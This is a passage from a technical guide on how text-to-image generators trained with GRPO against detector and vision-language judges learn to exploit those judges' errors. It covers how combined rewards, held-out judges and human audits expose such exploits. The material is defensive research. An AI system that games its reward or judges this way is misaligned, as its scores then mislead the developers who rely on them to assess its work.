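A KL penalty is worth including by default. For a GenEval or OCR reward, a developer can start with $\beta = 0.04$, the value in the released Flow-GRPO configuration, and run a second version at 0.01. The developer should also record how the program normalises rewards, since the same $\beta$ can be several times weaker in another program. The developer should compare the two versions' image quality at equal reward, because comparing at equal training steps favours whichever version has learned less.

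For finely graded rewards, the developer should normalize by a global standard deviation or skip that step, so that small differences in reward stay small. The KL penalty should also stay active for groups with equal rewards, following Ma and colleagues' result. This may require changing programs that discard those groups.

The choice of prompts also affects exploits. If the starting generator never draws a correct picture for a prompt, only pictures that the detector scores wrongly can earn a high reward. The developer can hold such prompts back until training on easier, related prompts has produced some correct pictures. A wider range of counting prompts would also leave fewer chances to find an exploit that works for only one of them.

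After training, the developer can weaken the effect of training without another run. Flow-GRPO trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to those of the starting generator. Zhang and Liu scaled this adapter down and measured the strict GenEval score again. It was 0.92 at full strength, 0.87 at three quarters, 0.77 at half and 0.51 with the adapter off. If scaling down reduces an exploit or a pale background faster than it lowers the score, it may be better to release the model with the adapter at lower strength.

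### Curves to log

The training reward alone can't show when a run goes wrong, so the developer should log several other curves beside it:

- **Quality on other prompts.** *GRPO-Guard* tracks PickScore during training on the GenEval and OCR rewards. At least one image-quality measure, such as DeQA, should accompany the preference score, because a preference score can miss a loss of quality. In Tong and colleagues' OCR runs, ImageReward rose while DeQA fell.
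- **KL divergence from the starting generator.** A sudden rise while the reward barely improves means that the pictures are changing in ways the reward doesn't measure.
- **The probability ratio.** verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of a training library, advises that the mean ratio should stay close to 1. A wide spread can mean that the learning rate or the clipping range is too large.
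- **Clipping at each limit, for every denoising step.** If the upper limit never takes effect, nothing is restraining the reinforcement of high-scoring pictures.
- **The spread of rewards within groups.** The share of groups with equal rewards shows how much of the batch still provides a signal. In the other groups, a very small standard deviation warns of amplified noise.
- **Simple properties of the pictures.** For an OCR reward, the most useful is the share of each picture covered by text. For a detector reward, it is the number and size of the boxes and how much they overlap.

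The developer should also save pictures made from the same few dozen prompts and the same starting noise at regular intervals during training, including some prompts that the starting generator fails. A pale background or a growing banner is easy to see when these pictures are side by side, and the developer can use the saved versions of the generator to go back to where it first appeared.

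## Adding a second detector or another judge

A second judge can catch a well-drawn picture that the detector wrongly accepts, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake. A developer can add the second judge's score to the reward, treat disagreement between it and the detector as a warning, or keep it out of training and use it only to measure the results.

A judge loses much of its value as a check once it becomes part of the reward. Suppose one detector accepts a striped blanket as a zebra and a second rejects it. While the second stays outside training, it keeps rejecting blankets however common they become, and the gap between the two scores reveals the problem. If the developer adds it to the reward, blankets no longer receive the full reward. But training now favors pictures that both detectors accept, so the two will come to agree on nearly everything the generator produces, including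 any wrong picture that fools both. Because training produced that agreement, it is no longer evidence that the pictures are right.

### Combining verdicts in the reward

Suppose two detectors each wrongly accept a share $p$ of wrong pictures, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The share of wrong pictures that fool both is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each detector accepts a wrong picture with probability $p$ = 5%, both accept 0.25% of wrong pictures when their errors are independent, and about 2.6% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. In the correlated case, the second detector accepts 52.5% of the wrong pictures that the first accepts.

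The table also includes false rejections, assuming that each detector rejects 10% of correct pictures.

| Rule | False acceptances, independent | False acceptances, correlation 0.5 | False rejections, independent | False rejections, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Both must pass the picture | 0.25% | 2.6% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Either may pass the picture | 9.75% | 7.4% | 1% | 5.5% |

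Requiring both detectors to pass a picture is the same as taking the minimum of their binary scores. It lowers false acceptances but raises false rejections, especially for pictures that detectors already handle badly. If each detector rejects 40% of correct pictures with a half-hidden object, the minimum rejects 64% of them when errors are independent and 52% when the correlation is 0.5. Adding a second detector to stop exploits may therefore push the generator harder towards pictures with objects laid out separately.

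If three detectors each wrongly accept 5% of wrong pictures and wrongly reject 10% of correct ones, and their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers these rates to 0.7% and 2.8%. But if two of the three always make the same mistakes, they decide every vote, and the rates stay at 5% and 10%.

Averaging is the most common design, but it gives partial credit to pictures that fool only one judge. In a group of 24 pictures where four are correct, four fool one of two detectors, and sixteen fail both, the mean gives the four exploits a score of 0.5 and an advantage of +0.65, so training reinforces them. The minimum gives them a score of 0 and an advantage of −0.45. If the group contains no correct pictures and only one exploit, the mean gives that exploit an advantage of +4.8 under the published GRPO formula, the same as if it had fooled both detectors. The minimum gives every picture 0,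 so the group has no effect on training.

An average also depends on how widely each score varies. In the example pictures that Hong and colleagues show, scores from HPS, a model of human preferences, range from about 0.23 to 0.34, while Grounding DINO's range from 0.4 to 1.0. In a plain average of the two, the detector's score would determine most comparisons. *UniGen-1.5* (2025) averages four scores, two of which are raw similarity values that probably vary little. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) rescales its scores to between 0 and 1 before averaging them. These scores come from two quality models, PaddleOCR, and the detector reward from Flow-GRPO.

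That last mixture and T2I-R1's reward each contain only one object detector. *RealGen* (2025) combines two detectors, but they look for signs that an AI made the picture, not for objects. A limited search found no study that trains a generator against several object detectors at once. The case for doing so is based on arithmetic and on what researchers know about detectors' errors outside training.

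### Do detectors make the same mistakes?

Two detectors can err on the same pictures even if they have nothing in common, because some pictures are hard for any detector. Suppose both err on 41% of hard pictures and 1% of easy ones, and one picture in ten is hard. Each then errs on 5% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each type, both err on 1.7% of pictures, almost seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent across all pictures. Mask2Former and Mask DINO fit this pattern on COCO photographs, since the accuracy of both fell steeply as occlusion increased.

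Detectors can also share errors because they were trained on the same photographs. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) describes an inspection of thousands of COCO masks that found imprecise outlines, unlabelled objects and wrong labels. Two detectors trained on those labels could both learn, for example, to draw loose outlines that let background colour into GenEval's colour check. The paper doesn't measure how often detectors share an error, though.

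Training on perfectly labelled photographs can also lead a detector to make mistakes, if they show an object in only a few typical settings. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, point out that COCO's dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. GenEval's detector recognised such a table in an image from an old generator, but it labelled a table from the newer generator Bagel as a bench, with confidence 0.86. A second detector trained on COCO could easily make the same mistake, while one trained on furniture catalogues probably wouldn't.

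A second detector isn't a dependable defence against adversarial textures. Security researchers have found that a pattern made to fool one image classifier often fools others, even ones with a different architecture. The same could happen with object detectors, especially if they share a backbone or training data.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) measures how much detectors' errors overlap. For each image, it takes the proportion of results that every detector gets wrong. It averages this over all images and subtracts the average from 1. A value near 1 means at least one detector is nearly always right. This value is an upper limit on what an ensemble could achieve, because a reward program can't identify which detector is right when they disagree.

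### Why the average can mislead

Training selects images for their effect on the detectors, but an average error rate is measured on images that weren't selected this way. The average therefore matters less than whether the detectors share an error that the generator can learn to trigger.

A pair of detectors with a lower joint error rate can be the more dangerous reward if the generator can easily reproduce the errors they share. One pair might err together on 2.6% of wrong pictures, but for unrelated reasons, such as an odd shadow in one picture and an unusual angle in another. Reinforcing one of these errors does little to make the others more likely. A second pair might err together on only 0.25%, but always on pictures with a striped blanket in place of a zebra, which the generator can draw at will.

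Training could still find an exploit even if only 0.25% of the generator's pictures fooled both detectors. At that rate, about 6% of groups of 24 would contain at least one such picture, or roughly three of the 48 groups in each Flow-GRPO epoch. At 2.6%, almost half the groups would. A second detector delays the discovery of a shared error, perhaps long enough for correct pictures to become common first.

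Two detectors that make different errors are more useful than two accurate ones that make the same errors. Before training, a developer can collect wrong pictures that the first detector accepts, run the second detector on them, and look for a common feature among those that both accept. If many of them share a feature that the generator can easily draw, the developer has reason to choose a different second judge.

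### What combined rewards achieved

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with rewards from HPS, from Grounding DINO and from both together. The two judges have different biases, HPS towards vivid colours and Grounding DINO towards simple scenes with obvious objects. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains than either alone, but the pictures still had oversaturated colours and malformed objects.

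Replacing HPS with ORM, the multimodal model that checks the prompt, would leave much of the same gap. In the earlier test on 202 pairs of clean and malformed pictures, the tie counts imply that on at least 90 pairs (about 45%), Grounding DINO and ORM each scored the two pictures equally, so neither could tell the clean one from the malformed one.

ArtifactReward is a judge designed to detect only unrealistic artifacts. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains any, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. The model's weights stay fixed, while an automatic procedure improves the question using about 200 labelled pictures. The procedure finds the pictures that the current wording gets wrong, has a language model suggest what went wrong and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that classify the pictures best. The final wording mentions irregular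 lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

ArtifactReward preferred the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on two, for an accuracy of 80%. The best existing judge, ImageReward, reached 68%. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 200 tuning pictures were separate from the test pairs. If they weren't, 80% is an overestimate.

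Adding it to training raised the realism rating on the WISE benchmark in every run.

| Reward | Janus-Pro-1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | Janus-Pro-7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.355 | | 0.547 | |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
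| T2I-R1's mixture | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Combining HPS and Grounding DINO, which have different biases, worked better than using either alone at both generator sizes. Adding the specialised judge helped more. Aesthetic ratings usually fell when the reward included HPS. With the combined reward, the smaller generator's rating fell from 0.596 to 0.521. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to less exaggerated colour.

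The evidence for ArtifactReward comes from other multimodal models, not people, and those models may share some of its errors. ArtifactReward preferred the malformed picture in 39 of the 202 pairs, so with longer training a generator could learn to produce malformations that it misses.

Combining more rewards can still make a good generator worse. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a baseline that trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score, with GenEval and OCR rewards added in separate stages. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model's images to the original model's 29% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 40% of the time.

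The same paper tests how to add a judge that looks for a known fault. Its developers audited 205 failures of a trained generator and found two recurring problems, garbled text that nobody had requested and photographic realism in place of a requested style. They then had a vision-language model flag both problems during training. One version added a bonus for avoiding them. Another used a veto:

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

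Here $z$ is the picture's normalised preference score, and $v$ is 1 if the model flags a problem and 0 otherwise. A flag removes any positive preference score, but its absence adds nothing, so the generator can't raise its reward just by avoiding flags. With the veto, Gemini preferred the trained generator to the starting one in 63.5% of comparisons, against 52.6% with the bonus. With PickScore as the preference model, the figures were 57.1% with the veto and 41.9% with the bonus.

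The veto did much better than the bonus, but not better than leaving the fault-finder out, which gave 64.2% and 58.1%. Runs with the veto and runs without the fault-finder failed on different prompts. Averaging the weights of one generator of each kind raised the figures to 66.0% and 62.6%. Each setup used one random seed, so the small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between veto and bonus is large and appeared with both preference models and both judges.

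### Disagreement as a warning

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, optimises one proxy reward and uses two other judges to decide which pictures need a KL penalty. For each judge, the program calculates a picture's win rate $w$, the share of other pictures in the batch that score lower. The picture's uncertainty is then

$$U = w_{\text{proxy}} - \frac{w_{\text{aesthetic}} + w_{\text{ImageReward}}}{2}$$

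A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the OCR reward but only 20% on the aesthetic model and 30% on ImageReward has an uncertainty of 0.70, which is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, 0.25. One that beats 95%, 80% and 70% on the same three rewards has an uncertainty of 0.20. GARDO penalizes only the pictures with the highest uncertainty, roughly 10% of the batch. Because it compares ranks, the judges' scales don't matter. It ignores the opposite disagreement, so a correct picture that the detector wrongly rejects keeps its low reward.

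Even with the gate, a suspicious picture still receives its reward. GARDO also periodically resets the penalty's reference to the current generator, so if an exploit is already common by then, the penalty will no longer discourage it.

On the OCR reward, ordinary training without a penalty reached a text accuracy of 0.93 after 600 steps, but its HPSv3 quality score fell from 9.70 to 8.11. GARDO reached 0.92 with an HPSv3 score of 9.75. On the GenEval reward, part of GARDO's advantage came from a bonus for varied pictures. GARDO's HPSv3 score was 9.27 with the bonus and 8.61 without it, both well above the 6.73 of ordinary training. The gate and the resets together therefore account for most of the improvement, though the results table doesn't separate their effects.

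He and colleagues also tried adding the same judges to the reward, with weights of 0.8 for OCR and 0.1 each for the aesthetic model and ImageReward. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO. This favours using the judges as a gate if fast improvement on the main task matters, but they tested only one set of weights.

GARDO's two extra judges, an aesthetic model and ImageReward, are not detectors. The aesthetic model doesn't consider the prompt, and ImageReward gives one overall score, so an attractive picture of a striped sock in place of a tie might rank well on both and escape the penalty. The gate is better suited to catching noisy or ugly pictures. Its selection also changes late in training on a binary reward. When 95% of a batch passes, each passing picture beats only the 5% that fail, so its proxy win rate is 0.05, and the gate mostly selects the passing pictures that the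 other two judges rank lowest.

A second object detector could replace these judges, join them, or flag disputed pictures for a person to check. If two detectors' false acceptances correlate at 0.5, the second will reject 47.5% of the first one's false acceptances. Suppose the first detector passes 900 correct pictures and 100 wrong ones, and the second also rejects 10% of the correct ones. The second then rejects about 138 pictures, of which 48 are wrong. Checking those finds far more errors per picture than checking a random sample, but both detectors still accept the other 52 wrong pictures.

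### Training the judge alongside the generator

If the judge stays fixed during training, its errors stay the same and the generator can find them. *The Image as Its Own Reward* describes Adv-GRPO, which updates the judge during the run. For each prompt, it uses eight high-quality reference pictures made by Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. When pictures from the generator being trained score higher on average than the references, the program treats this as a sign of reward hacking and trains the judge to score the references higher and the generator's pictures lower.

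Adv-GRPO's PickScore was almost as high as Flow-GRPO's (22.78 against 22.82), and human evaluators preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons. But its judge learns to tell Qwen-Image's pictures from the generator's, rather than correct pictures from wrong ones, so a correct picture in the generator's own style counts as a negative example.

OCR and GenEval rewards follow fixed rules that the program can't train in this way. For them, the paper mixes the rule's score with the CLIP similarity between the picture and a reference:

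$$R = \lambda R_{\text{rule}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x, x_{\text{ref}})$$

When OCR was the rule, training with this reward and with Flow-GRPO both gave a text accuracy of 0.91, and evaluators preferred the aesthetics of the images trained with this reward in 85.3% of comparisons. The similarity term probably discourages giant lettering because the reference pictures don't contain it. But the term is also a second judge inside the reward, with its own errors, and it ties the generator to the particular layouts that Qwen-Image produced.

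A developer could instead retrain the detector on exploits that people have found, labelling the striped blankets as blankets. This would remove known errors but might introduce new ones, so the developer would need to repeat the false rejection tests. No experiment described here tests this with an image generator.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model isn't limited to COCO's classes or to comparing box centres, so it differs more from a COCO detector than a second COCO detector would. *MaskSense* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a generator trained on GenEval, and several developers now use these models in the reward itself.

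The simplest method, VQAScore, asks one question, "Does this image show" followed by the prompt, and takes the probability of "yes" as the score. Soft-TIFA, the method that Kamath and colleagues propose, asks a separate question about each object, attribute, count and relation. If the model gives the correct answers the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the score for the whole prompt is their geometric mean:

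$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{1/N}$$

If a picture's four clause probabilities are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, their geometric mean is about 0.46, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary average and 0.05 for the minimum. The geometric mean therefore lowers the score for one failed clause more than an average does, but unlike the minimum, it still distinguishes a picture with one fault from a picture with three.

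Kamath and colleagues compared these scores with human verdicts using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the model, Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4%, and TIFA, an earlier method that counts right and wrong answers, 91.6%. Soft-TIFA's lead over VQAScore was larger on pictures generated from longer, rewritten prompts (94.4% against 90.5%) than on pictures from the original prompts (94.2% against 93.5%).

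These figures don't directly measure how well a judge would work as a reward. AUROC compares pictures across different prompts, so a judge can do well partly by giving low scores to pictures for hard prompts, which are usually wrong. That doesn't help in GRPO, which compares pictures made for the same prompt. Kamath and colleagues tested Soft-TIFA for evaluating generators, not as a training reward.

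Kamath and colleagues also found that vision-language judges lose accuracy over time. They ran VQAScore with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each agreed well with people on generators older than itself and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because simple questions depend less on a picture's overall look, but they warn that it may drift too. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes, which would lower any judge's accuracy. A generator in training resembles a newer generator because its pictures become less like those used to test the judge.

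Checklist rewards can also make a generator worse. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses a language model to turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which Qwen3.6-27B answers. Training on this checklist alone washed out detail and dropped requested styles. Gemini and GPT-5.4 each preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's only 37% of the time. The damage resembles that from detector rewards, although Qwen3.6-27B is far more capable than a detector.

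With a preference model added, the generator still tended to make requested things too easy to recognise. Given a prompt for toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Questions about unrequested content reduced such additions, but they also led the generator to leave backgrounds empty when the prompt didn't specify them. Asking these questions only for prompts that require strict adherence raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%. A detector reward could likewise count a second dog in the background as an error only for those prompts.

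*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) learns the questions from human preferences. A model explains why people preferred one picture in each of 256 pairs and turns its explanations into general criteria. A regression keeps the criteria that best predict the preferences, and the pairs it still gets wrong are used to develop new ones. With these criteria, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the preferred picture in 62.5% of pairs on a separate benchmark. Without them, it did so in 26.5% when scoring pictures one at a time, largely because it often gave both the same score. Counting ties as half correct raises that figure to 58.0%, so much of the benefit comes from breaking ties, which is still useful for GRPO.

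Using the learned criteria as a reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium raised its score on the short prompts in TIIF, an instruction-following test, from 65.3% to 71.6%. With HPSv3 as the reward, the score was 68.8%. Thirty people chose among four versions of each picture, and they picked the version trained with the learned criteria 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The human study used only 20 prompts, so the advantage might be smaller or larger on others.

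*WeLM-Image* (2026) uses four separately trained vision-language judges, one each for agreement with the prompt, aesthetics, lettering and naturalness. The first checks objects, counts and positions, as well as actions and negation, which a box detector can't check. Separately trained judges can still make the same errors. In the FLUX.2-dev runs with the veto, the main preference model, the checklist judge and the fault-finder all used Qwen3.6-27B, so an object that this model misperceives could pass all three.

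### Judges that only watch

A held-out judge has no influence on training, so training does not reward the generator for exploiting the judge's errors. But if the judge shares an error with the reward, exploiting that error can raise both scores. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro with Grounding DINO as the reward, its ORM score rose too, which they attribute to both judges emphasising object recognition. The rise could reflect clearer objects, shared errors or both, so ORM is a weak check on Grounding DINO.

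In a more informative comparison, Shao and colleagues trained Meissonic, a generator that fills in hidden image tokens step by step, on GenEval-style prompts. They then scored its images for the GenEval test prompts with both the usual detector and Qwen-VL-Plus, which was not used in training.

| Prompts | Detector, before | Detector, after | Qwen-VL-Plus, before | Qwen-VL-Plus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
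| All | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Two colours | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The generator also improved when scored by the held-out judge, Qwen-VL-Plus, but by 0.22 overall instead of the detector's 0.32. On position prompts, the gain was 0.32 with Qwen-VL-Plus and 0.76 with the detector. Almost all of that difference comes from the pictures made before training, of which Qwen-VL-Plus accepted 64% and the detector only 10%. The averages aren't enough to tell which judge was right. If Qwen-VL-Plus was right, more than half of the detector's measured gain on these prompts came from making correct layouts easier for the detector to recognize. If it was too lenient, for example by accepting a dog wearing a tie as a dog to the right of a tie, more of the gain was real.

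Average scores also hide false acceptances. After training, Qwen-VL-Plus gave a higher overall score than the detector, but it could still have rejected some pictures that the detector passed. A developer should therefore compare verdicts picture by picture to track how often the held-out judge rejects a picture that the reward accepts. Suppose it rejects 30 of 600 passing pictures (5%) before training and 133 of 950 (14%) afterwards. The generator has probably learned to exploit detector errors, and the developer can look for them in those 133 pictures. A rate that stayed at 5% would be more reassuring, but only about errors that the two judges don't share.

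The best held-out judge differs from the reward in its training data, its underlying model and how it evaluates images. For a Mask2Former reward, a vision-language model that answers one question per clause is a better choice than another COCO detector. If the reward already uses Qwen, the judge should come from another model family. The developer should also test the judge beforehand on incorrect images that the reward accepts, because a judge that accepts them too can't reveal those errors.

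Even a held-out judge gradually loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to choose settings or saved versions of the generator. The FLUX.2-dev experiments used Gemini to pick the best of five saved versions from each run, on the same 1,000 prompts used for the reported win rates. GPT-5.4 was not used for selection, so its verdicts are more independent. For the best run with the in-house preference model, the win rate was 57.2% with GPT-5.4 as judge and 66.0% with Gemini, but for the best PickScore run the two almost agreed (62.3% and 62.6%). Choosing among five versions applies far less optimization pressure than thousands of training updates, but a developer who makes many such choices should save one judge and some prompts for the final measurement.

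## Checking with human auditors

A held-out judge can share the detector's errors, so the final check on a trained generator needs human auditors. They are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes, but training can't exploit those mistakes if the developer never uses the auditors' judgments as a reward.

### GenEval's score and people's

The largest comparison of GenEval with human verdicts comes from the December 2025 paper that introduced GenEval 2. Kamath and colleagues generated one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts with each of eight generators. They then generated a second set from longer, rewritten prompts with the six generators trained on such prompts. Three people judged each of the 7,742 images, for a total of 23,226 annotations.

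Each annotator answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the image fits the prompt and whether its objects are well formed. Asking both helped annotators judge fit separately from quality. The instructions show an image for "two dogs" in which one dog has two faces, and the right answers are yes for fit and no for quality. Kamath and colleagues took the majority answer and reported only the results for fit. All three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the images.

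The table shows the scores for the original prompts. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score | Gap in points | Gap if error rates were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7 | 8 |
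| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10 | 7 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 18 | 11 |

GenEval's score for Gemini is 17.7 points below the score people gave it, the largest such shortfall for any generator tested. GenEval ranks Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people rank it first. With rewritten prompts, people accepted about 95% to 97% of the images from each of the four strongest generators, so GenEval has almost no room left to measure progress.

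Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to generated images looking less and less like the COCO photographs the detector was trained on. In COCO, toothbrushes usually appear in bathrooms or in someone's hand. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush in the air above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird.

Much of the widening gap could also arise without any change in the detector's error rates. If the detector always passed 87% of correct images and 10% of wrong ones, its scores would fall further below people's as generators improved, because it would have more correct images to reject and fewer wrong ones to accept. Nobody measured these two rates, but they reproduce the gap to within about two points for six of the eight generators. Gemini is the clearest exception, because the detector must have rejected at least 19% of Gemini's correct images, more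 than the 13% assumed here.

The gap also depends on the annotators. In 2023, GenEval agreed with people on 83% of images, but Ghosh and colleagues already found human scores 7 to 11 points above the detector's. Their annotators accepted 57% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 42.5% in the later study. The two studies used different images and questions, so neither figure is a fixed standard.

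Kamath and colleagues chose generators to cover several years of releases and the strongest current models. They didn't select for generators trained against GenEval, so their study shows where the detector makes mistakes but not whether training exploits them.

### What a gap between scores hides

Out of 1,000 Gemini images, people would accept 931 and the detector 754. (GenEval averages six tasks of slightly different sizes, so the real counts may differ a little.) The detector therefore makes 177 more false rejections than false acceptances, but these totals aren't enough to calculate either number. It rejected between 177 correct images, if it accepted none of the 69 wrong ones, and 246, if it accepted all of them. Between 0% and 9% of the images it accepted could be wrong.

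One more figure would settle the question. Let $g$ be the gap and $D$ the share of images on which the detector and people disagree. Then

$$\text{false acceptances} = \frac{D - g}{2}, \qquad \text{false rejections} = \frac{D + g}{2}$$

If they disagreed on 20% of Gemini's images, about 1.2% of all images would be false acceptances and 18.9% false rejections.

An automatic judge can accept nearly the same share of images as human auditors and still disagree with them on many individual images. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts with negation, compares its automatic judge with people on 600 images. People accepted 34.3% of them and the judge accepted 36.8%. But the judge passed 46 images that people rejected and failed 31 that people accepted, so 21% of the images it passed were wrong.

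*Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) reports only totals for its extended version of GenEval. On prompts with five objects, the program accepted 10% of images and one of the paper's authors accepted 7%. The paper describes the scores as closely aligned, but if both cover the same images, the author rejected at least three in ten of the images the program accepted.

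Training against the detector should narrow or reverse the gap between GenEval's score and people's, because it makes false rejections rarer and can make false acceptances more common. If GenEval's score rises to match people's, a developer could mistake this for better agreement.

The gap between detector and human judgments can also inflate a reported gain. Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%. If the detector undervalued the starting generator by 7 points, as it did with the larger version of the same model, people would have accepted about 70% of its images before training. Even if they accepted 95% afterward, the true gain would be about 25 points instead of 32.

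### Designing the audit

The developer should generate the audit images with the settings users will get, using many prompts and one image per prompt. A generator that has lost variety produces nearly the same image from every seed, so 30 images for one prompt may provide little more evidence than one.

Auditors also need images that the generator made from the same prompts before it was trained on the detector's reward. They can use these images to check whether training caused a fault, and to find acceptable images that the detector wrongly rejects and the trained generator has learned not to make.

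A random sample contains few errors when most images are correct. The developer should therefore also sample the highest-scoring images and those on which the detector and a held-out judge disagree, because exploits are likely to be common in both groups. If the reward is binary, the developer can rank the images that pass by the detector's confidence. The developer must record how many images each group contains, because the final rates depend on it.

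Suppose the trained generator makes 10,000 images and people check 200 from each of three groups.

| Group | Images | Checked | People accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and held-out judge both pass | 8,900 | 200 | 98% |
| Detector passes, held-out judge rejects | 500 | 200 | 45% |
| Detector rejects | 600 | 200 | 40% |

People checked 400 passing images and found that 114 of them, or 28.5%, were wrong. This rate is far higher than the rate among all passing images because half of the checked images came from the small disputed group. Scaling the errors in each group to its full size gives 178 + 275 = 453 false acceptances, or 4.8% of the 9,400 passing images. It also gives 240 false rejections, or 2.6% of all correct images. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the score from 94.0% to 91.9%.

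In this example, checking extra disputed images makes the estimated error rate only slightly more precise, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 for 400 passing images chosen at random. But auditors find 114 wrong images instead of about 19, which makes it much easier to see what the wrong images have in common.

#### What to ask

An auditor who knows that a picture should contain a tie may mistake a striped sock for one. Ghosh and colleagues had annotators begin by listing every object they could recognise. An audit can go further and withhold the prompt until the auditor has made this list.

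The auditor should then judge each part of the prompt separately. In their study of GenEval 2's longer prompts, Kamath and colleagues gave annotators a checklist. For "three green candles, and six red kangaroos to the right of a green koala", the annotators marked each number, colour, object and position as right or wrong. With a single yes-or-no answer, an image with five kangaroos would get the same mark as one with none.

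Auditors' answers about each clause of a prompt also help locate the detector's errors. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) reports that four annotators judged object presence, count, placement and orientation on 120 pairs of prompts. The paper evaluates object detection separately from the complete pipeline, whose accuracy was 87.1%. A developer can do the same to decide whether to replace the detector or rewrite the position rule.

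Auditors should answer a separate question about image quality, as in the GenEval 2 study, and the developer should report the answers. Otherwise the audit will miss defects such as smeared backgrounds and plastic-looking fur in images that match their prompts.

#### What to hide

Auditors shouldn't see the score, the detector's boxes or which generator made the image, and images from before and after training should appear in random order. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of work on AI search engines, recommends similar precautions for language-model judges. It also recommends reporting both kinds of error instead of one overall correlation.

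*SANEval* (2026) shows annotators the image with the detector's box and the program's full log. This lets them trace each false acceptance to the detector or to the language models that check its output. It may also make them more likely to agree with the detector, since a box labelled "tie" can lead them to see one. Auditors can avoid this and still trace errors by first judging each image without the box or log, then opening the log only when their verdict differs from the program's.

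### How many images to check

If a fault occurs in a share $r$ of images, the chance that an audit of $n$ images includes it is $1 - (1-r)^n$, the same formula used earlier for finding an exploit in a group of $n$ images. Setting this chance to 95% and solving for $n$ gives the sample size the audit needs.

| Share of images with the fault | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
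| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the fault rate when an audit finds no faults. If people check 300 images and find none, the true rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of images checked.

These figures hold only if auditors notice every fault. If they notice only half, a fault in 2% of images is as hard to find as one in 1% that they always notice, so the sample has to double.

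An audit of 100 images can reveal a common exploit, but it can't show that training left the error rate unchanged. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 5% to 10% of passing images, the developer needs to audit about 430 passing images from each version of the generator.

### Correcting automatic verdicts

A developer can cheaply score 10,000 images automatically but may be able to afford only 100 human labels. In *Do NOT Classify and Count*, Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) test a way to combine automatic scores with human labels. They asked three generators for images of one to six animals of a given kind, collected 10,000 images from each generator, and scored the counts with the detectors DETR and YOLOv8 and the multimodal model LLaVA. Two researchers labelled 100 images per generator.

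If a detector passes a share $t$ of correct images and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and the true share of correct images is $p$, the detector will report

$$q = t\,p + f\,(1-p) \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DETR passed 57 of the 61 images that people accepted and 6 of the 39 that they rejected. It passed 62.7% of all 10,000 images. The formula gives a corrected share of 60.6%.

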